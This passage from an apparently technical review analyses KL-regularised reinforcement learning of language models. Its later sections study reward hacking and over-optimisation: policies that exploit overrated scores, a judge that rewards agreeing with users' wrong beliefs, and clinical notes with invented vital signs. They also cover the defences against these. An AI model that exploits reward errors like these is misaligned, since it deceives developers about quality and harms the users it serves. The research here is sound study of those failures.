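At small β, the last term becomes negligible and β log Z_i approaches the best reward available from state i. Each state then has a single score equal to its own reward plus the best reward available one move later, and a move to a higher-scoring state is more likely than the reverse move. Song and Zhu estimated these scores from the transitions measured in round eight, without using the rewards. The estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the predicted scores in the safety task and 0.61 in the physics task. Rescaling the temperature cannot change a correlation, so these results do not depend on the fit, but they come from only 8 and 12 states respectively.

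Both tasks have answers of at most 32 tokens and only a few options, so they test how training reweights a small set of responses. This is very different from training on a prompt where one response in a million is correct.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman constructed an example small enough to compute exactly, in which the policy is too simple to match its target. A response is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct. The reference policy chooses each token based on all the earlier ones and produces a correct response 35% of the time. The policy being trained uses only the previous token, so it chooses the third token without access to the first.

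Dymetman maximised the usual objective by gradient ascent, starting as near to the reference policy as this restriction allows and computing every average exactly.

| β | Most likely responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

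As β falls, π* approaches the filtered model, which gives a total probability of about 49% to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the trained policy almost never produces these six sequences.

If a middle token of 1 sometimes follows a 0 and sometimes a 2, the policy cannot distinguish the two cases when it chooses the last token, so it must sometimes be wrong. To always be right, it must use each middle token after only one first token, which limits it to at most three of the nine correct sequences. More variety therefore means lower accuracy, and β determines how the objective weighs the two. A gain of one percentage point in success offsets an increase in KL divergence of 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.2 at β = 0.05, so at small β the policy gives up variety for accuracy.

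This explains a collapse from nine sequences to three, but not from three to one. A policy that copies its first token twice produces only 000, 111 and 222, always succeeds, and can keep the three in their reference proportions. Its KL divergence is about 1.7, lower than that of any policy that always produces the same one of the three. It therefore achieves a higher objective than the policies in the last three rows of the table, but gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman reports a related failure in a policy that can represent the filtered model because it sees all the earlier tokens. This policy still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy, because the early updates pushed so strongly towards correct answers that it settled on a few before it got near the target. Starting from the solution for a moderate β largely prevented this.

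Dymetman points out that the restricted class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. But the closest one, measured by forward KL divergence, succeeds only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference policy. In this example, no policy in the restricted class is both accurate and varied.

The collapse occurred with all eight random reference policies that Dymetman tried. But real language models can condition on every earlier token, so they don't have this limitation. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model. The example cannot show how often this happens for mathematics or code, or how large the gap is. It also has no sampling noise and only one prompt, whereas a real network must answer thousands of prompts with the same parameters.

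### Success over many attempts

Studies often find that reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but not more likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, documented this for mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 other problems.

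| Updates | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, one attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

It is tempting to blame the limit on amplification for these results, but the formula predicts something else. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

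1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability of at least one success in k attempts rises with p, the probability of success on a single attempt, for every k. The tilted distribution raises p on every prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a model at the optimum would also be more likely to solve those prompts within 256 attempts.

The rise can be large even where the limit keeps single-attempt success low. With a base success rate of one in a million and β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 2.2% of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the reference policy. At such a β, the limit on amplification does little to prevent the policy from solving problems when it has many attempts.

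The trained model's single-attempt success rate in the table was also well below what the limit allows. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds on about 99% of attempts at any problem that the reference policy solves once in 256 attempts. If training had reached that rate on the problems in the table, single-attempt success would have been around 67%, not 42.5%.

The fall over many attempts must therefore have another cause. These runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model near its reference. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that favours one line of reasoning because it works on many problems can suppress another that a few problems need. The accuracies that Yue and colleagues measured on a benchmark of scientific problems fit this explanation. Training increased both the number of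 problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with zero accuracy. The tilted distribution would never reduce a positive success rate to zero.

Lower randomness in the outputs only partly explains why the trained model does worse than the base model over many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, measured by entropy. The trained model then did slightly better over many attempts but still fell short of the base model.

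When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, single-attempt success stayed about the same, but success over 128 attempts was much lower than without the penalty. The formula explains why such a small penalty offers little protection to rarer solutions, though not why the result was worse than with no penalty. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in success offsets the penalty on 10 units of divergence, more than the 6.9 needed for perfect success on a problem with a base rate of one in a thousand. In the theorem-proving experiments of Kruszewski and colleagues, however, a penalty with β = 0.1 did prevent the loss of success over many attempts. The two experiments also differ in task and model, so β may not be the only reason for the different outcomes.

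### How GRPO changes the success rate

In Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, the log-odds of success after any round exceed those of the reference policy by at least 2/β, because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5. At β = 0.1 the increase is at least 20, which raises a reference success rate of one in a million to at least 99.8%.

Mroueh compared the predicted success rates with those of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on school mathematics at β = 0.1. On 1,319 test questions, each answered 50 times, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly approached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others. It barely moved on questions where it had started at zero, as the theory predicts. The average distance between the measured rates and the predicted final ones shrank during training but levelled off well above zero.

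Mroueh attributes the remaining distance to computational and statistical errors. The comparison is also loose because the theory leaves out GRPO's clipping and describes prompts on which training has reached the optimum. The model never trained on these test questions, so any improvement on them had to carry over from other questions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO without the KL penalty. They treat training as a continuous process and use exact averages. With s standing for the success rate on a prompt and η for the learning rate, their equation for a reliable checker becomes

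ds/dt = η·(s(1 − s))^(3/2)

The right side is positive whenever s is between 0 and 1, so the success rate approaches 1 from any positive starting point. No partition function limits the final value, but the reference policy determines how long training takes. Solving the equation shows that training from a small base success rate A₁ takes a time of about 2/(η√A₁) to reach a success rate of one half. A prompt with a base rate of one in a million therefore takes about 100 times as long as one with a base rate of one in a hundred. If s is zero, its rate of change is also zero, and Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot create a solution to which the model initially gives no probability.

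Their analysis also includes competition between correct answers. In their model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and updates change an answer's score more when the policy samples it more often. The more common of two correct answers therefore gains probability relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward. Over time, the correct answer with the highest initial probability takes over, whereas the tilted distribution would keep the two in their original proportions. This reduces the variety of answers to a prompt, but not success over many attempts, because the success rate still approaches 1.

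### Solutions that the reference model almost never produces

Most of the evidence from Yue and colleagues suggests that training concentrates on problems that the base model can already solve. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, it reached at least one correct answer through valid reasoning, so its successes were not mainly lucky guesses.

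There are also a few exceptions. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not, although it solved 20 in total and the base model solved 23. Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, slightly raised success over 256 attempts, from 67.2% to 67.7% on the training problems and from 69.1% to 69.7% on the test problems. The theorem-proving models that Kruszewski and colleagues trained also solved a few new problems.

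Such exceptions do not contradict the formula. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand fails all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training multiplies this rate by 50, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, and the solution will look new even though the model could produce it before training.

The limit of exp(1/β) on amplification also holds only for a fixed reference policy and a positive β. Repeatedly replacing the reference loosens the limit, as a smaller β would, and removing the penalty eliminates it. With enough training, even a success rate of one in a million could then approach 1.

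Sampling sets a stricter limit in practice, because training has to sample a correct response before it can learn from one. If one response in a million is correct, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight will contain a correct response.

This limit applied to the run in the table. If each update used one batch of 128 problems with eight responses each, 450 updates gave the model about 230 attempts at each training problem, close to the 256 attempts in the test. Most problems that the base model failed in the test would therefore have produced few or no successes to learn from during training. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the responses per problem from eight to 32 slightly improved success over many attempts, but not enough to overtake the base model. They leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake it.

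However, a model does not need to succeed on every problem separately, because what it learns from one problem can raise its success rate on another. Single-attempt success on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, although the model never trained on them. A model can therefore get past the sampling limit by learning from problems within its reach until it occasionally solves harder ones.

A stronger model can also supply the first successes. Yue and colleagues compared a seven-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The trained version scored well above the base model at every number of attempts, so a model of this size could represent solutions that it rarely found on its own.

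*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines this kind of help with reinforcement learning. The method samples many responses to find problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, gives a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. Success rates rose both on one attempt and over 256 attempts for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This is evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's coverage. But the teacher provided the missing solutions, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning would have found them unaided. In the formula, the guidance raises the starting success rate for reinforcement learning.

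## What if the highest rewards are mistakes?

The reward in the exponential formula is the score from a reward model or a checking program, and that score can be wrong. Write v(y) for the true value of a response and e(y) for the error in its score, so that r(y) = v(y) + e(y). Then

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(v(y)/β) · exp(e(y)/β)

so tilting amplifies an error as strongly as an equal amount of real quality. If some poor responses have very high scores, they supply a growing part of Z as β falls, and good responses lose probability to them.

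### One overrated response

Suppose the reference policy gives good responses 10% of the time, and these have a true value of 1 and a reward model score of 1. One poor response has probability 10⁻⁶ and a true value of 0, but the reward model scores it 1.5. All other responses have a true value and a score of 0. The average true value therefore equals the total probability of the good responses.

| β | Good responses | Overrated response | Average score |
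|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.006% | 0.86 |
| 0.104 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 96% | 4% | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 82% | 18% | 1.09 |
| 0.04 | 27% | 73% | 1.36 |
| 0.03 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 1.50 |

The overrated response draws level with the good ones where its lead in score equals the charge for its rarity:

β = (1.5 − 1)/log(0.1/10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.043

The size of the error matters more here than the rarity of the overrated response. Doubling the lead from 0.5 to 1 would raise the crossing to β ≈ 0.087, while making the overrated response a million times rarer would only lower it to 0.020. If the good responses were as rare as the overrated one, fine-tuning would make the overrated one more probable than them at every β.

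The average true value starts to fall well before the crossing. By the earlier formula for how probabilities change with λ = 1/β, the slope of the average true value is

d(E[v])/dλ = Cov(v, r)

with the covariance taken under the tilted distribution. Lowering β helps as long as better responses tend to have higher scores among those the tilted policy produces. Once the covariance turns negative, the average score keeps rising while the true value falls, which is called over-optimisation. In the table this happens at β ≈ 0.104. A developer who watches only the score will not notice.

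Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes a similar example with five responses, in which the two rarest have scores far above their true value. As β decreases, the average true value rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 at a β of about 0.16, then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. In a second version, the badly overrated response is the most common one, with a reference probability of one half. Any tilt then lowers the average true value. A limit on amplification does not protect against a mistake that the reference policy already makes often.

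Wahi also gives a general bound. If all errors lie in an interval of width W, the average error under a policy can exceed the average error under the reference policy by at most W·√(KL/2). For W = 1, the bound is 0.1 at a KL divergence of 0.02. At a divergence of 2 it is 1, which is no constraint because two averages within the interval can never differ by more than its width.

### When Z is infinite

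The scores in these examples have a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where errors have no maximum and very large ones are not rare enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, and so is the soft value. The objective then has no maximum, and there is no tilted distribution.

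Some policies then reach enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, and its KL divergence is 0.15. Another policy, which raises the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.001%, also increases the average by about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the rewards were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, an increase of 15 would need a divergence of 150.

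The second policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. If the extreme rewards come from errors, and true value is itself light-tailed, the policy's average true value is almost the same as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They acknowledge that training may not find these policies, and think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

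For light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, they prove the opposite. If true value has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The partition function makes this easy to see. With v and e independent under the reference policy, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

Z = E[exp(v/β)] · E[exp(e/β)]

The tilted distribution of v is then the same as under a perfect reward with the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence. If v and e are both Gaussian with equal variance, the same gain in true value requires twice the KL divergence that it would under a perfect reward.

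The weak point is the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. They describe a case where errors are normally distributed for responses with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Tilting then favours responses in that range with large positive errors. As β falls, the average true value approaches 1, although far better responses exist.

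### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One, based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The other, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Both score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Random sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

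A light-tailed score is evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. A limit on response length keeps Z finite, so the case of infinite Z is an idealisation of one where a few extreme scores dominate Z.

Over-optimisation is nevertheless common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that true reward first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its reference. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains this, rather than heavy tails. The table above partly supports them, since it shows that a single bounded error is enough to produce the pattern.

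Later evidence makes the light tails less reassuring. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to search directly for token sequences that an eight-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. With a KL penalty, the rewards of the policy's outputs had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. So a reward model can seem well behaved on ordinary text and still make extreme errors on the sequences an optimiser finds.

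### A penalty that replaces the exponential

Zhang and colleagues change the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order a, for a above 1, is

D_a(π‖π_ref) = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^a] / (a − 1)

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. It approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1. Because it raises the amplification factor to a power, it charges much more for a few very large factors. With a fixed limit on this divergence, the best policy (unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses) is

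π(y) = π_ref(y) · (r(y) − t)₊^(1/(a−1)) / C

The subscript + means that responses scoring below the threshold t get zero. The normalising constant C is now an average of a power of the reward, which can be finite where the average of the exponential is not. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain in measured reward is then also finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, but they do not prove that true value rises.

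For a = 2, amplification is proportional to r − t. In the example with one overrated response, setting t = 0 amplifies that response 1.5 times as much as a good one and gives it a final probability of 0.0015%. The tilted distribution at β = 0.1 has about the same KL divergence, 2.3, but gives the overrated response a probability of 0.15%.

This penalty suppresses a rare response just as strongly when the response deserves its score. With right-or-wrong rewards and a base success rate of one in a million, reaching a 50% success rate requires a KL divergence of 6.2 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 12.4.

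To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and evaluated it with a stronger reward model not used in training. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. The evaluation score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. However, all the penalties had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

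*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) analyses the closely related chi-squared penalty for rewards estimated from limited data. Choosing β is still a compromise, because too large a value makes training overly pessimistic about good responses and too small a value lets the model exploit errors in the reward estimates.

### How much tilting can a reward model support?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should have smaller errors and so allow a smaller β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much smaller β can be. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true preferences to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a reference policy and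 weighted each one in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the small model's score. The sum of these exponentials over the pool takes the place of Z, so they could study the tilted policy at any β without training it.

At the best β, the gain in true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this curve explained 99.1% of the variation, compared with 79.5% for √M. A log M curve explained 98.8%, so the data for that model are not enough to choose between √(log M) and log M. The fits were slightly worse with noisy labels.

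Their theory assumes Gaussian true rewards and limits the gain to

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that K should grow like log(pM). Beyond that point, more divergence mainly exploits errors. For a rough idea of what this means for β, take p = 1 and the Gaussian relation K = σ²/2β². Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 then lowers the suitable β only from 0.28σ to 0.20σ.

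The pools limit what this experiment can detect. No response in a pool can become more than 8,192 times as likely as it was, and a pool has less than a 1% chance of containing a given one-in-a-million response, so the overrated response in the table above would almost always be missing. Aouad and colleagues therefore measure the effect of fairly common errors. A policy trained for long enough could still find rarer ones.

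### Finding the errors before training

The developer can also correct the reward before tilting. An expert labels some responses with their true value, and the developer uses these labels to repair the reward model or the instructions of an AI judge. Responses from the reference policy are a poor choice for labelling because they seldom include the ones that the judge overrates. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose choosing responses with a method they call envelope sampling instead.

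They consider every reward that the true one might plausibly be, given the judge's scores. Each of these rewards has its own tilted distribution. For each response, they take the highest probability that any of these distributions gives it, and then normalise the results. In the simplest case, the judge's errors on any two responses differ by at most S. If π* is the policy tilted by the judge's scores, the sampling distribution is

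π_env(y) = π*(y)·w(y)/C, with w(y) = 1/(π*(y) + (1 − π*(y))·exp(−S/β))

The weight w is close to exp(S/β) for a response that π* rarely gives, and close to 1 for one that it nearly always gives. The resulting distribution is again a tilted distribution, for the judge's score plus a bonus of β·log w. The new constant C bounds how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, for a given variance of the remaining errors under π_env.

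One experiment used trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate every tilt exactly. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time. A judge that favoured agreement with the user raised this to 37.7% at β = 0.25. The error was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers from the reference policy, but fell to 2.1% when the same number of labels were on envelope samples.

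They also trained a model to write clinical notes, with a judge that rewarded completeness and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
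| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A third language model, not physicians, measured the quality, and the averages come from three training runs. Labelling samples from π* also worked in both tasks, because the overrated responses are common in those samples. The envelope has an advantage when the judge overrates several kinds of response by different amounts or underrates responses that π* now rarely produces.

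Drawing envelope samples can take a lot of computation. The simplest procedure draws from π* and keeps each response with a probability proportional to w. For the clinical notes, they chose S so that the procedure kept about 80% of its draws, but in one simulation at β = 0.5 it would need about 240,000 draws for each accepted sample. Fine-tuning with the bonus avoids the rejections, but so far their evidence that this works comes only from small examples. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is close to the truth, which a developer usually cannot verify.

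### Pooling several models

The method of Wang and colleagues, which raises the reference probabilities to a power before tilting, extends to any number of models. They call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP:

π(y) = p₁(y)^ω₁ · p₂(y)^ω₂ ⋯ / C

Each p is a language model's probability or the exponential of a reward, each ω is a weight, and C is a single new normaliser. The weights come from a small set of questions with known answers, so a faulty reward can receive little weight or even a negative one. In the paper's multiple-choice experiment with an artificial reward, the weight became negative when the reward favoured the correct answer less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing. A high score was then evidence against an answer. With the power fixed at 1 and negative weights ruled out, the weight on such a reward fell to zero, which leaves the reference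 policy unchanged.

Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the best combination of models for a choice between two answers, when each model's evidence is Gaussian. If each model is right 84% of the time, four independent models together are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, four reach 90%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

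The second experiment pooled four language models on school mathematics, with no separate reward model. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers per question, and all four scored them. Picking the top-scoring candidate raised accuracy from 44.1% to 66.0% when Qwen2-1.5B wrote the answers, and from 63.6% to 76.9% when Qwen3-0.6B did. But Phi-3.5-mini, one of the four, was right 81.5% of the time on its own. When it wrote the candidates, the pool reached 84.3%, about the same as the best version of best-of-N. The large gains therefore come mostly from a strong model choosing among a weak model's answers, so they are weak evidence of protection from faulty rewards.

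### Should a rare response with a high score gain probability?

The limit on amplification depends only on a response's reference probability and the scores, so it applies equally to a rare mistake and a rare excellent answer. Suppose the score of 1.5 in the first example were correct. The limit that seemed to protect against a mistake would then hold the best response to a probability of 0.15% at β = 0.1.

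The right reading depends on how often such scores are correct. If the score of 1.5 is correct with probability q and the true value is otherwise 0, moving probability from the good responses to this one raises the expected true value only when 1.5q is above 1, so q must exceed two thirds. For a program that checks a formal proof, q is close to 1, and the limit mostly delays useful learning. For a learned reward model, an extreme score on an unusual text is much more suspect. The more responses a developer searches, the more likely the highest score is to be an error.

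A larger β helps when errors are rarer than good responses. In the first example, any β between about 0.06 and 0.15 leaves the good responses with at least 96% of the probability. But a larger β lowers the success rate on prompts where good responses are rare, and it does not fix errors that are already common. Choosing β also requires an independent measure of quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the point at which true reward begins to fall, but its guarantee that such a point exists does not cover soft best-of-N sampling. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), soft selection among 75 candidate robot actions only modestly reduced the harm from overestimated scores, and no single temperature was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

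Bounded rewards keep Z finite and limit amplification, and they help most when the cap is near the score of a good response. In the first example, a cap of 1 makes the overrated response tie with the good ones, so its probability never exceeds a hundred-thousandth of theirs. But a cap also removes the incentive to improve on a good response. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where the largest gains and losses matter most but a capped reward would not reflect differences in their size. Bounding the reward is also not enough to prevent over-optimisation, which occurs in Wahi's example even though every score lies between 0 and 1.

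An ensemble reduces errors that its members do not share, but it requires running every model on every response. Suppose a second reward model gives the good responses 1 and the overrated one 0. The averages are then 1 and 0.75, so the overrated response never overtakes the good ones. If the second model gives it 0.7, its average is 1.1, and it overtakes them only below β ≈ 0.009, rather than 0.043. If the second model also gives it 1.5, as it might after training on the same data, averaging changes nothing.
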